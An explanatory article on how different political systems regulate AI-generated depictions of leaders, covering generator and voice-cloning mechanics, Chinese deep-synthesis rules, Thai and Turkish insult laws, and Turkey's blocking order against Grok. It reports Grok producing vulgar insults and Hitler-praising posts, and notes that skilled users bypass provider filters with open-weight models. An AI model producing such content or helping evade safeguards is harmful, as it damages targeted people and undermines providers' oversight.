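# Rules for AI depiction of political leaders across different political systems

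## What is being regulated, and where rules can act

AI depiction of political leaders is the use of generative artificial intelligence to make pictures, voices, videos or written satire of presidents, monarchs, ministers and candidates for office. Cartoonists and impressionists have depicted leaders for centuries, but generative AI now lets a person with a phone and no particular skill make a clip of a president that passes for a recording. Opponents, supporters, foreign propagandists and governments all make such depictions. According to Euronews' *Politicians' AI-use on the rise as Russia shares fake Putin selfie* (2026), the Russian embassy in South Africa shared an AI-generated image of the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

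Governments regulate AI depictions of political leaders through criminal law, election law and rules for internet companies. AI companies regulate them through terms of use and by building their systems to refuse some requests. The rules differ a great deal between political systems, but each has to act at one or more of the few points between one person requesting a depiction and another person seeing it.

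### How a request becomes a picture, a voice or a video

A generator is an AI system that makes images, audio, video or text from a user's request. The company that offers it to the public is its provider. Most image generators work by removing noise. *When Safety Collides* (2026) describes how developers train them by gradually adding random noise to images until only noise remains, while the model learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the words of the request. This usually happens on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate component, the decoder, turns back into pixels. A conference talk from AI Engineer (2026) describes the same sequence of compressing, generating and decoding for video.

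Image generation is partly random. MIT's *Generative Models of Images* compares it to rolling dice, since a request for a bird can produce a robin one time and a parrot the next. Two requests for a prime minister asleep in parliament will also produce different pictures. Because a provider cannot tell from the prompt exactly what picture will result, it has reason to check the picture as well as the prompt. The leader's likeness (a recognisable face, body or voice) comes either from the training images, where heads of government appear often, or from a photograph the user uploads.

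*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model that can copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Any head of government leaves hours of usable speech on the public record. The model reduces the sample to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that captures how the person sounds, and then reads out any text in that voice. If the user also supplies a transcript of the sample, the copy keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and change it. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges in its ethics statement that this kind of cloning may enable impersonation.

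Video models now produce face and voice together. LTX-2.3, the model that *One Take, Many Cameras* (2026) builds on, generates a picture and its soundtrack jointly so that the lips move in time with the words. Such models have lacked a way to choose the speaker's voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) adds one using an extra layer in the network, a fairly short round of further training and a brief recording of the chosen speaker. In a test with 30 speakers, three separate voice-recognition programs rated its output closer to the real speaker's voice than the output of five dedicated cloning systems. Those programs measure how alike two voices are, not whether a listener would believe the speaker.

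### Caricature and deepfake

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A caricature exaggerates its subject and does not try to pass as a record of events. It is a form of satire, which ridicules people in power to make a point. The same AI generator can make both, sometimes from requests that differ by only a few words. Deepfakes and caricatures differ in whether a viewer could mistake them for a record of real events.

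The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual material made with face-swapping software. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) examined 659 academic papers that define the term explicitly or implicitly. Deceptive purposes appeared in 94.7% of them and non-deceptive ones in 16.7%, with some papers covering both. A language model did most of the sorting, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution, but the imbalance is far too large to be a sorting error. Because the word is so often tied to deception, lawmakers who use it without defining it leave open whether it covers honest uses.

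In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, journalists, influencers and political consultants. They sorted AI depictions of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and whether the depiction flattered or attacked the candidate.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
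|---|---|---|
| Promotes the candidate | "Soft fake": a cloned voice of the candidate singing | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
| Attacks the candidate | "Deep roast": a filter that turns the user's face into an angry, scolding candidate | "Deep fake": a speech altered to include controversial statements |

The hostile caricature that leaders object to is the deep roast. Daepp and colleagues reserve "deepfake" for depictions that are both hostile and hidden. The wider definition above also covers the auth fake, because a realistic clip of a minister speaking fluently in a language they never learned shows something that did not happen, no matter who approved it.

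Indian creators told interviewers that they often made the use of AI obvious, partly because they feared defamation charges. "We purposefully made it more cartoony", one consultant said of a flattering image of a candidate, and he thought the message still got through. People who deceive have little reason to tell an interviewer about it, so the study is better evidence of why satirists signal that they are joking than of how many hidden fakes circulated.

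How obvious a fake is also depends on the viewer. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, after her arrest, realistically altered to show her in tears. Officials answered criticism by calling the picture a meme. In Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), an Associated Press report, a Republican consultant says that people who live online would recognise the meme at once, while their grandparents might not, because it looks real. Levy Armstrong holds no office, but anyone who makes a realistic picture of a leader can also call it a joke.

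A fabricated video can also be based on something a leader really said. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026), from a US fact-checking site, found that a video of the vice president was AI-made, although Vance had in fact asked for "another chance" at a summit. Borderline cases like this make AI images hard to sort, and *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) needed seven categories of purpose for the images it studied, from defamatory and conspiratorial to harmless and artistic.

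### From request to viewer

*Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), a briefing from the European Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, groups the options for lawmakers under technology, creation, circulation, target and audience. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses a shorter chain, which DataGuidance summarises as creation, publication and consumption. For depictions of leaders, it helps to be more concrete and follow a single item through five points: request, generator, file, platform and viewer.

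In October 2026 a fake video on X showed Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, collapsing face first on arrival in Fiji. The video began with a request to an AI generator. **Refusal** acts at that point, when the provider's system declines or dodges the request. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study of text models by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, lists several layers at which companies shape what a model will produce: the choice of training data, adjustments in later training, standing instructions, and automatic filters that run while the model is in use. A user who meets a refusal often cannot tell which of these caused it, and the Board warns that the model's own explanation is unreliable. States can also impose duties at this stage, as China does.

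A provider that refuses a request acts before any harm occurs, but with the least information. It sees the words and perhaps the picture, but not where the user will post it or under what caption. A picture that is plainly a joke on a satire page may deceive readers on a page made to look like a news site. Refusal also works only when the provider controls access to the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the filters. Daepp and colleagues found that such limits affected what ordinary users made, while makers with more technical skill worked around them.

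The generator then returns a file, and a rule can require a **label** on it. A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear. A hidden label is a machine-readable mark in the file's data or in the content itself, where it is also called a watermark. Two fact-checks from the same week show that a hidden label can help identify a video's source. For the Albanese clip, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Australian PM Collapsing, Falling Face First Into The Ground* (2026) relied on news footage of the arrival and on a detection tool, which put the likelihood of AI origin at 98.8%. For an unrelated clip of an officer rescuing a bear cub, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) used OpenAI's checking tool, which found a watermark that tied the video to OpenAI's products. However, someone had to think to check the bear video, and by then it was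 already in circulation.

The next place rules can act is the platform, a service such as X, YouTube or Douyin where users post and share content. The rule there is **removal**, at the demand of the leader, a court or an official, or under the platform's own policy. Unlike refusal, removal can take account of the caption and the setting, but it happens only after the content has been posted. In August 2026 the site gen-ai.news, in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, reported research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, on fabricated videos of two Ukrainian legislators. The clips had gathered about 130,000 views on Telegram channels in two weeks.

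The viewer is the last point on the path, and few rules bind viewers directly. Labels, fact-checks and their own sense of what is plausible help them recognise fakes. The head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center told Daepp and colleagues that she recognised a fake video of a US politician backing a Taiwanese party because, had it been real, the New York Times, CNN and the BBC would have covered the outcry.

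**Punishment of the maker** sits outside this sequence. A prosecution or lawsuit comes after the item has spread, but the threat of one can stop someone from typing the request. Insult laws, which punish disrespect towards a ruler, official or state, work this way, as do many election laws, which may apply only for a set number of days around a vote. Punishment depends on the authorities being able to reach the person responsible. In India, fear of legal action restrained influencers and consultants who worked under known names, and one influencer had become more careful after an arrest. Daepp and colleagues argue that this fear has much less effect on anonymous accounts and almost none on operators abroad. The person who posts a clip may also not be the one who made it, so lawmakers have to specify which of them a law covers.

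### Why leaders are a special case

Political leaders have a face and a reputation to protect, like anyone else, but they also hold power, and human rights law treats criticism of the powerful as the speech most in need of protection. The main text is *General comment No. 34* (2011), in which the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets the treaty's guarantee of freedom of expression in Article 19. Paragraph 38 says that the treaty places a "particularly high" value on uninhibited expression in public debate about political figures. It says that heads of state and government are legitimately open to criticism and opposition, and that an insult to a public figure is not enough by itself to justify a penalty. The Committee also voices concern about lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch, and says that a penalty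 should not be heavier merely because of who the target is. Other paragraphs extend the protection to images, to audiovisual and online material, and to expression that people find deeply offensive.

A state may still restrict expression if a law provides for it, if the purpose is on the treaty's short list (the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals), and if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The state must use the least intrusive effective means and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. Paragraph 28 is the most relevant to elections. Under it, a state may limit speech to protect the right to vote, for example against intimidation or coercion of voters, so long as the limits do not impede political debate.

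The comment predates the word "deepfake" by six years and does not mention forged recordings. In its closest passage, on defamation, the Committee says that such laws should not apply to expression that cannot be proved true or false, and that states should consider not penalising untrue statements about public figures published in error but without malice. This protection fits deepfakes awkwardly, because their makers fabricate the leader's voice rather than criticise the leader in their own. Supporters of regulation can argue that the protection was never meant to cover forged evidence. Opponents can reply that officials who answer to those leaders will end up with the power to punish falsehoods about them, and will be tempted to treat satire as falsehood. Much of the disagreement between political systems is over how far to trust those officials.

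The comment interprets the treaty for the states that have joined it and does not bind companies. The Oversight Board cites a separate UN text, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, to argue that AI providers should respect the same standards, even when a government asks for something else.

Against this stands the risk that people will act on a forged statement before anyone corrects it, as they would act on a president's real announcement of a ceasefire or a finance minister's order to close the banks. The Ukrainian clips showed legislators calling for surrender in the middle of a war. *Deepfakes of Indian and Russian Foreign Affairs Ministers Go Viral* (Anika K, November 2026) reported fabricated statements by S. Jaishankar and Sergey Lavrov. A fake 2023 image of a bombed Pentagon, though it did not depict a leader, set off a stock-market sell-off from which the market soon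 recovered. These cases show that such forgeries reach large audiences and can move markets, at least briefly. They are much weaker evidence that anyone changed a vote or surrendered, and Daepp and colleagues note that deceptive deepfakes played a smaller part in the 2024 elections than researchers had expected.

### Three test cases

Rules are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. Three cases about one fictional head of government cover most of the issues.

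In **the caricature**, a user has an AI generate a picture of the head of government as a crowned baby and posts it. The picture is obviously unreal, expresses contempt and makes no checkable claim.

In **the false confession**, the same leader is seeking re-election. Three weeks before the vote, someone posts a realistic, unlabelled clip in which the leader admits to taking a bribe. The leader never said it. The clip makes a specific factual claim about a candidate's conduct, and three weeks leaves time for a denial, though perhaps not for a court case.

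In **the false voting call**, voters hear the leader's cloned voice give the wrong date for the election. The message harms people who turn up on the wrong day, but it doesn't insult the leader and may not damage the leader's reputation. If it reaches voters by telephone, there is no platform to take it down.

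## China: control before anything is made

Chinese rules apply mainly to the user's request and the AI generator, the two earliest points at which a state can stop a depiction of a leader. A company that offers a generator to the public in China has to know who its users are and check both their requests and the output. Platforms are expected to review videos before publishing them, so a caricature of a Chinese leader can be blocked at several points before anyone but its maker sees it.

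The main rules are the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services, or Deep Synthesis Provisions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued them in November 2022 with the ministries for industry and policing, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, so the same rules cover an AI-written joke and a face-swapped video.

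### What the Deep Synthesis Provisions require

The 25 articles of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, place most duties on providers. Article 6 bans anyone from using a deep synthesis service to produce, copy, publish or pass on information that other laws prohibit, or for prohibited activities such as endangering national security, harming the nation's image, disturbing economic or social order, or harming other people's lawful rights. It also bans providers and users from producing or spreading fake news. Because the ban covers production, a user can break it without posting the result.

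Under Article 9, providers must verify each user's real identity through a mobile number, an identity card, a company registration code or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish anything. Anyone who asks for a rude picture of the president therefore knows that the provider can trace the request.

Article 10 matters most for depictions of leaders. It requires providers to review what users enter and what the system generates, by machine or by hand. Providers must also keep a "pool of characteristics", a library for recognising "illegal and negative" content. The Provisions let each provider decide what to store in it, which could include names, phrases or facial measurements. A provider that finds such content must deal with it, keep records and report it to the authorities. It can also warn the user, restrict or suspend the service, or close the account.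 Because the duty covers "negative" content, providers must act even on content that breaks no law.

Article 14 requires providers of tools that edit faces and voices to prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and to get that person's separate consent. It does not require the provider to confirm that consent was given, and it has no exception for public figures. An ordinary user has no realistic way to ask a head of state for permission, so almost any edited clip of a leader will lack it.

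Under Article 15, companies offering tools that generate or edit faces or voices must carry out a security assessment or hire a professional body to do it. The same duty applies to tools for making objects and scenes that might involve national security, the national image, national interests or the public interest. Objects can be politically sensitive even when no person is depicted. Fortune (2022) reported that Chinese censors cut off a sales livestream after the host held up an ice cream cake resembling a tank, one day before the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

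None of the Provisions' 25 articles mentions leaders, satire or parody. A provider deciding whether to draw the president as a crowned baby has little guidance there beyond the phrase "image of the nation". It has good reason to read that phrase broadly, because regulators can punish it for letting too much through. Article 12 requires it to run an appeals channel for users, but no article penalises it for refusing a lawful request.

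The Provisions set no fines of their own. Article 22 leaves punishment to other laws, with heavier penalties where the consequences are serious, and lets police impose administrative penalties or open a criminal case. Article 21 lets regulators ask a risky service to stop registering users or updating its content. The enacted text does not contain the $14,500 maximum fine given in *China's Deep Fake Law Is Fake*, an article from AFCEA, a US defence and communications association.

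All these duties apply only where there is a service. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022, official Chinese text) limits the Provisions to internet information services provided within mainland China. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to check their identity or request, and first encounters the controls when they try to post the result.

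### The content rules that name leaders

The specific ban on mocking leaders comes from rules for online video, and the most detailed of these predate the Provisions. In January 2019 the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body under the broadcasting regulator, published two documents, one on how short-video platforms should run their reviews and one listing 100 kinds of banned content in 21 categories.

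According to the South China Morning Post's *China orders short video apps to censor all content*, the 2019 rules barred users from making animated images or short clips out of national leaders' speeches and from mimicking leaders' gestures or dress. RADII's *Shamanic Rituals and Shaking Shoes* quotes a clause against wearing clothes, hats or shoes with leaders' faces on them and folding or shaking the fabric to make odd expressions. An image generator can now produce such expressions in seconds. The rules also barred spoofs of foreign leaders that might cause international disputes.

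China Film Insider reported that the 2019 standards treated parody of a national leader as an example of damage to China's image. Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions uses nearly the same phrase, but the example comes from an industry body, and neither the CAC nor a court is bound to follow it when applying Article 6.

The law firm Guantao explains in *"最严"短视频审查新规* that the 2019 documents are industry standards that are not legally binding. The association can publicly criticise a member that ignores them, expel it, or report suspected illegality to the authorities. Regulators also refer to the standards when enforcing binding law, so platforms have a practical reason to comply.

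The 2019 platform rules require platforms to check every video before it goes up, along with its title, description and comments. Software first screens for sensitive words and images, and human reviewers look at whatever it flags. Platforms need at least one reviewer for every thousand new videos a day, and RADII estimated that some would need more than 10,000 reviewers. An account that uploads banned material more than a few times in a week, or posts one serious violation, goes on a blacklist that platforms share. Guantao notes that, for a set period, platforms may not open upload accounts for the people on it.

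The association tightened the standards in December 2021. The research group China Media Project found that the new version banned "teasing", "sarcastic" and "contemptuous" content about the political system, its laws and its policies. It also forbade attacking, denying or weakening the "core" of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the official term for the position of Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and China's president. The bans extended to captions, emoticons, music and sound effects, so a caricature that avoids Xi's face could still break them through its soundtrack.

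No rule mentioned both deepfakes and leaders until June 2022, when the broadcasting regulator and the culture ministry issued a code of conduct for livestream hosts that banned 31 behaviours. One of these was using deepfakes to tamper with images of party or state leaders, according to the South China Morning Post's *China bans over 30 live-streaming behaviours*. The China-Britain Business Council (CBBC) adds that the ban also protects heroes and martyrs, and that the code applies to virtual and AI-powered hosts as well as human ones.

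The code binds livestream hosts and platforms, not everyone with an AI generator. Article 24 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions narrows this gap slightly by requiring deep synthesis providers that also run online cultural or audiovisual services to follow the broadcasting and culture authorities' rules as well.

### The 2023 generative AI measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, moved control to an earlier stage, the model itself. The CAC and six other government bodies issued them for services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 repeats the ban on harming the nation's image and adds a ban on content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Under Article 9, a provider bears the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so it cannot defend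 a forbidden image by arguing that the user alone made it.

Under Article 14 of the Measures, a provider whose model produces forbidden content must stop the generation, remove the content, report it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Repeating this procedure after each forbidden picture makes the model less able to draw a leader or more likely to refuse. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC.

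If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Neither the Measures nor the Deep Synthesis Provisions mention leaders or satire.

### How Chinese products treat leaders

In September 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that ERNIE-ViLG, an image generator from the search company Baidu, labelled political leaders' names as sensitive and returned no picture. The Deep Synthesis Provisions had not yet taken effect, so Baidu was filtering leaders' names before any rule written for generators required it.

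Similar filters apply to uploaded images. In April 2025 TechCrunch found that the online video generator from the Chinese start-up Sand AI rejected photographs of Xi Jinping, of Tiananmen Square and of the man who faced the tanks there in 1989. Renaming the files did not help, which suggests that the filter examined the images themselves. Hailuo, a video generator from the company MiniMax, also blocked photographs of Xi but accepted those of the square. This suggests that each company chose what to block, since a single official blacklist would have given the same result in both products.

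ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, went further in February 2026 with its video model Seedance 2.0. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026), citing early test users, reported that the company stopped accepting photographs of real people one day after the model went viral. ByteDance gave no reason, but Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, thought the move looked like "preemptive risk control".

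That inference is plausible and fits the timing. The consent rule in Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions would also explain the change, as would fear of fraud or celebrity lawsuits. Because ByteDance blocked every real face, the change is weak evidence that the company was thinking about leaders. The blocks on Xi's photograph at Sand AI and MiniMax are much better evidence of political filtering, although they also don't show whether an official asked for them.

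Douyin has also built a database of well-known people's portraits to detect impersonation, according to People's Daily (2025), the Communist Party's newspaper. The article's examples involve celebrities and a well-known athlete, and it does not specify whether the database includes leaders.

Chinese platforms also carry videos made with foreign generators, which the filters in Chinese generators cannot block. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* (2026) noted that clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are popular there and usually the funniest, because many Chinese models avoid anything subversive. The writer saw no clips there of Mao Zedong sharing a beer with his rival Chiang Kai-shek, though such jokes were routine in their Instagram feed. This is one person's browsing, but it suggests that platform review catches much of the material that never passes through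 Chinese generators' filters.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Regulators supplement the standing rules with campaigns, short periods of intense enforcement. CADE's *China targets AI deepfakes in live-streams* reported a November 2025 statement by the CAC that authorities had removed more than 8,700 items and acted against over 11,000 accounts that used AI to impersonate public figures in online sales. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator began removing AI-altered versions of television dramas about the classic novels, history, the revolution and national heroes. In its report on that campaign, People's Daily (2026) advised creators never to make distorting or mocking versions of public figures without permission.

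The largest campaign aimed specifically at AI content came shortly before the Lunar New Year in February 2026. The CAC announced the removal of more than 540,000 illegal AI items from Douyin, WeChat and Weibo, and action against more than 13,000 accounts. The campaign mainly targeted unlabelled and low-quality material. In May, China Daily's *每日一词* (2026) reported that platforms had cleared over 520,000 short videos since January and punished more than 68,000 accounts. That total covers staged and misleading videos of all kinds, including those made without AI.

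ChinaTalk called the February total a drop in the bucket, comparing it with roughly 34 million videos posted on TikTok and 100 million on Meta's services in a single day. The comparison is loose because neither company's figure covers the Chinese platforms in the campaign, and most of those videos would not be illegal AI content. ChinaTalk also observed that unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find on Chinese social media months after labelling became compulsory in September 2025, which is a better reason to doubt the strength of enforcement.

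None of the published totals separates depictions of leaders from egg adverts and fake disasters. The totals are evidence of a large effort against AI fraud and clutter, but they do not measure how often officials act against political satire. A system that blocks most satire when users request it would leave little to count.

Users also face punishment for mocking local officials. Zheng reported in *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (2026) that cyber police had punished two people for posts mocking a village official over a pair of "gold" earrings. The case, which did not involve AI, came to light as the CAC published new rules for online content creators, which took effect on 1 September 2026.

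### The official case and its critics

Chinese officials say these controls are needed to keep order and prevent fraud and false news. *Fighting Fakes*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that when the CAC issued earlier rules on AI-made audio and video in 2019, it warned that deepfakes could disrupt social order, harm people's interests and create "political risks". The stated aims in Article 1 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions include protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and promoting "Core Socialist Values".

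To make its case, People's Daily cited a fabricated video of a well-known athlete selling eggs from their hometown. A product linked to the video recorded more than 47,000 sales. The paper also described how an invented report of a large fire caused public panic. The account behind the report had used AI to produce 4,000 to 7,000 false news items a day, earning more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) daily. The head of content safety at a news platform admitted that AI-made images and videos can go unflagged for hours.

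That delay is a fair argument for acting at the generator, because preventing a fake avoids the need to correct it. But the same examples are evidence against the claim that the system works, since they come from an article published almost three years after the Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect. They also all involve fraud and false reports. The official argument is strong for those harms but much weaker for an obvious caricature, which doesn't defraud anyone or claim to report an event. To justify restricting caricature, officials have to rely on social order and the national image.

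Critics mainly object that the Chinese rules are vague. AFCEA argued that their general principles leave prohibited conduct open to wide interpretation. When the broadcasting regulator announced the 2021 short-video standards on the social network Weibo, users asked whom the rules covered, how monitoring would work and how to appeal. One user, quoted by China Media Project, predicted that without proper oversight the detailed rules would amount in practice to "suppressing dissent". Zhou (2022), in *China: Religion and Dissent Excluded from Live Streaming*, expected the code for livestream hosts to punish jokes about Xi.

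The charge of vagueness fits the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the 2023 Measures, where a phrase such as "the image of the nation" could mean almost anything. It fits the short-video standards less well, because a rule against shaking a hat to distort a leader's face is unusually precise. China Film Insider thought the examples made the limits somewhat less ambiguous. The objection to the standards is that they clearly forbid ridicule of people in power, which the UN Human Rights Committee considers the kind of speech most in need of protection. China signed the Committee's treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the treaty's guarantee of free expression does not bind Beijing as it does the states that have joined.

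Critics also say China applies its rules unevenly. ChinaTalk found that AI clips mocking foreign rivals circulate with little trouble, including supposed live footage of US soldiers arresting Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. In late 2022, according to AFCEA, the research company Graphika found a pro-Chinese operation using an AI-generated news anchor to comment on US gun control, though few people watched the videos. These cases suggest that officials care more about whom a depiction embarrasses than about whether it is AI-generated.

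### The three test cases under Chinese rules

A provider would probably block the caricature of the head of government as a crowned baby at the request stage. Its filter could catch the leader's name or an uploaded photograph, and its review of results could catch a recognisable face that the filter missed. If the user made the picture with a foreign generator or an open-weight model and turned it into a short video, the video would still face review by the platform, which bans parodies of leaders. The ban would apply even if the picture were labelled and nobody could mistake it for a photograph. The platform could also close the user's account and report the user to the authorities. A caricature of a foreign leader would be more likely to get through, particularly if that leader's government were on poor terms with Beijing.

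The false confession breaks the rules in more ways. It is fabricated news under Article 6, it uses a face and voice without consent, and its maker has not labelled it. If it spread anyway, Article 11 would require the provider to issue a correction and report the matter to the CAC. China has no national popular vote, so releasing the clip three weeks before polling day makes no difference to the outcome. The rules also create a problem for a genuine recording of a leader admitting to a bribe. Hong Kong Free Press reported that the 2019 standards listed criticism of Communist Party leaders among the content that platforms must remove. Reviewers who follow that list have reason to block the recording even if it is genuine.

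The false voting call is the hardest of the three for this system to stop. Chinese citizens vote directly only in local elections, but the same trick would work with any official announcement. A filter has no reason to block a sentence giving a date, so a provider would have to recognise the cloned voice itself. Video platforms never review the call because it travels by telephone. If the caller used a registered Chinese service, identity checks and stored logs could lead the police to them afterwards. A caller who downloaded an open-weight voice model such as Qwen3-TTS would leave no such logs.

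## Laws against insulting leaders

Insult laws take effect later than the Chinese controls. Prosecutors step in only once the content is public, and nobody checks the request or the file before then.

Most insult laws predate generative AI and apply to it without mentioning it. The prosecutor has to show that an expression referred to a protected person and was insulting. How the defendant made it and whether anyone believed it are irrelevant. Labeling a picture as AI-made is therefore no defense to a charge of insult, though it can rebut an accusation of deception. An obvious joke can help the prosecution, since it leaves little doubt that the maker meant to ridicule.

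### Thailand and other monarchies

Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code, the country's lèse-majesté law, punishes anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, the queen, the heir-apparent or the regent. Each offence carries three to 15 years in prison. Truth is not a defence, and any member of the public can file a complaint. The section does not protect prime ministers.

According to *The unsayable* (2026), a report by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), Thai authorities prosecuted at least 461 people under section 112 between May 2014 and July 2026, and courts sent at least 199 of them to prison. The average conviction rate was 79.6%. Since 2024 courts have refused about nine in ten bail applications. Of 320 cases brought since November 2020, 177 concerned online expression. FIDH campaigns against the law, but its figures are minimum counts based on case records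 kept by Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, a group that defends many of the accused.

Several of the convictions were for altered or satirical pictures, which did not have to deceive anyone to be illegal. In 2015, long before AI image generators, police charged a factory worker who, according to Firstpost, had clicked "like" on a doctored photograph of the king and shared it with 608 friends. In June 2023 a court convicted a woman over an edited image of the king changing the seasonal clothes of Thailand's most revered Buddha statue, which was shown in an evening gown from a princess's fashion label. The court held that the post made the king look ridiculous. In September 2025 a cartoonist received a suspended six-year sentence for four cartoons on Facebook.

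People who share satire made by others face the same penalty, and each post adds to the sentence. Mongkhon Thirakot is serving 46 years for 25 Facebook posts, some with clips from an American comedy show and a cartoon series.

In Thailand, the boundary between insulting the king and criticising the government is unclear. In May 2026 a court acquitted the politician Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit, who had criticised the purchase of COVID-19 vaccines. JURIST's *Thailand criminal court acquits political leader of lèse majesté charges* (2026) reported that the court acquitted him because his criticism was aimed at the prime minister, not the monarchy. In the same month an appeal court reversed the acquittal of an MP over banners about the same purchase, which involved a company the king indirectly owns, and sentenced the MP to three years. Someone who posts a picture of a Thai minister therefore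 cannot be sure whether a judge will treat it as an insult to the king.

Trying to change the law is also risky. In January 2024, the Constitutional Court ruled that campaigning to amend section 112 amounted to an attempt to abolish Thailand's constitutional system (Human Rights Watch, 2026). An amnesty for political cases took effect on 24 August 2026, but Thai Lawyers for Human Rights reported that the bill before the Senate excluded section 112 cases in all circumstances. The law also affects people outside Thailand through AI models. When the Oversight Board asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a protest flyer against the king, it got a refusal that cited lèse-majesté laws.

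Cambodia adopted a similar offence in 2018, with one to five years in prison for insulting the king. Article 30 of Saudi Arabia's 2017 counter-terrorism law sets five to ten years for portraying the king or crown prince, directly or indirectly, in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute. The word "portraying" already covers AI-generated pictures. Because the law treats such disrespect as terrorism, these cases go to a special court.

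### Turkey's article 299

Article 299 of the Turkish Penal Code punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison, and a court can increase the sentence by one-sixth if the insult was public. Insulting an ordinary person carries three months to two years. Prosecutors need the justice minister's permission to take an article 299 case to trial, but this is a weak safeguard because the president appoints the minister.

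Turkish prosecutors rarely used article 299 before Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became president in 2014. *When a news report is deemed defamation*, a trial-monitoring report from Turkey's Media and Law Studies Association (MLSA), notes that decisions under the article rose nearly fivefold between 2014 and 2015. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that over 11,000 people were prosecuted in 2021 and criticizes the justice ministry for not publishing comparable figures since. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *207 minors convicted in Turkey in 2025 for insulting Erdoğan, government*, citing the newspaper BirGün, reported that Turkey prosecuted 309 children in 2025 for insulting the president or the state. Courts convicted 207 of them and suspended 152 of the sentences. The figures for children combine two offences, so they cannot show how the use of article 299 alone has changed.

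Some defendants argue that their work is satire. In July 2026 a court jailed the comedian Deniz Göktaş before trial over a stand-up routine with some 9.5 million views on YouTube. One joke described Erdoğan as having grown from a "shy dictator" into one confident in his identity. According to AP's *Turkish comedian sent to jail to await trial*, Göktaş had told prosecutors that his approach was satirical and that he had not meant to insult anyone. The court has yet to rule on that defence.

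### The order against Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions that users of X ask in public posts. In July 2025, after an update loosened its limits on political topics, it answered some Turkish users with vulgarities about Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Other replies offended religious values.

The Ankara chief prosecutor opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint and asked a court to block access to the Grok content. The Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace agreed on 9 July. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber-law specialist at Istanbul Bilgi University, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) called it the country's first such ban on content from an AI tool. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the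 first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) described Turkey as the first country to censor Grok officially.

Although the complaint was about insult, the legal basis for the blocking order was an internet law that lets courts restrict content to protect national security and public order. A blocking order requires only a web address, whereas Article 299 requires a defendant. A chatbot can't be one, so prosecutors would have had to argue that the insult came from the user who asked the question or from an engineer in California. The transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, put the responsibility on whoever sets the software's limits. He said it was "unacceptable for it to insult people upon request," as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025).

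The order had limited effect. X removed some of the 50 posts and hid others from users in Turkey. A wider ban on Grok was not enforced, and Bianet, a Turkish news site, doubted that anyone could block the chatbot separately from X. xAI said that it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. Grok was also producing posts that praised Adolf Hitler that week, so the Turkish order was only one of several pressures on xAI, and it is hard to say how much of the company's change it caused.

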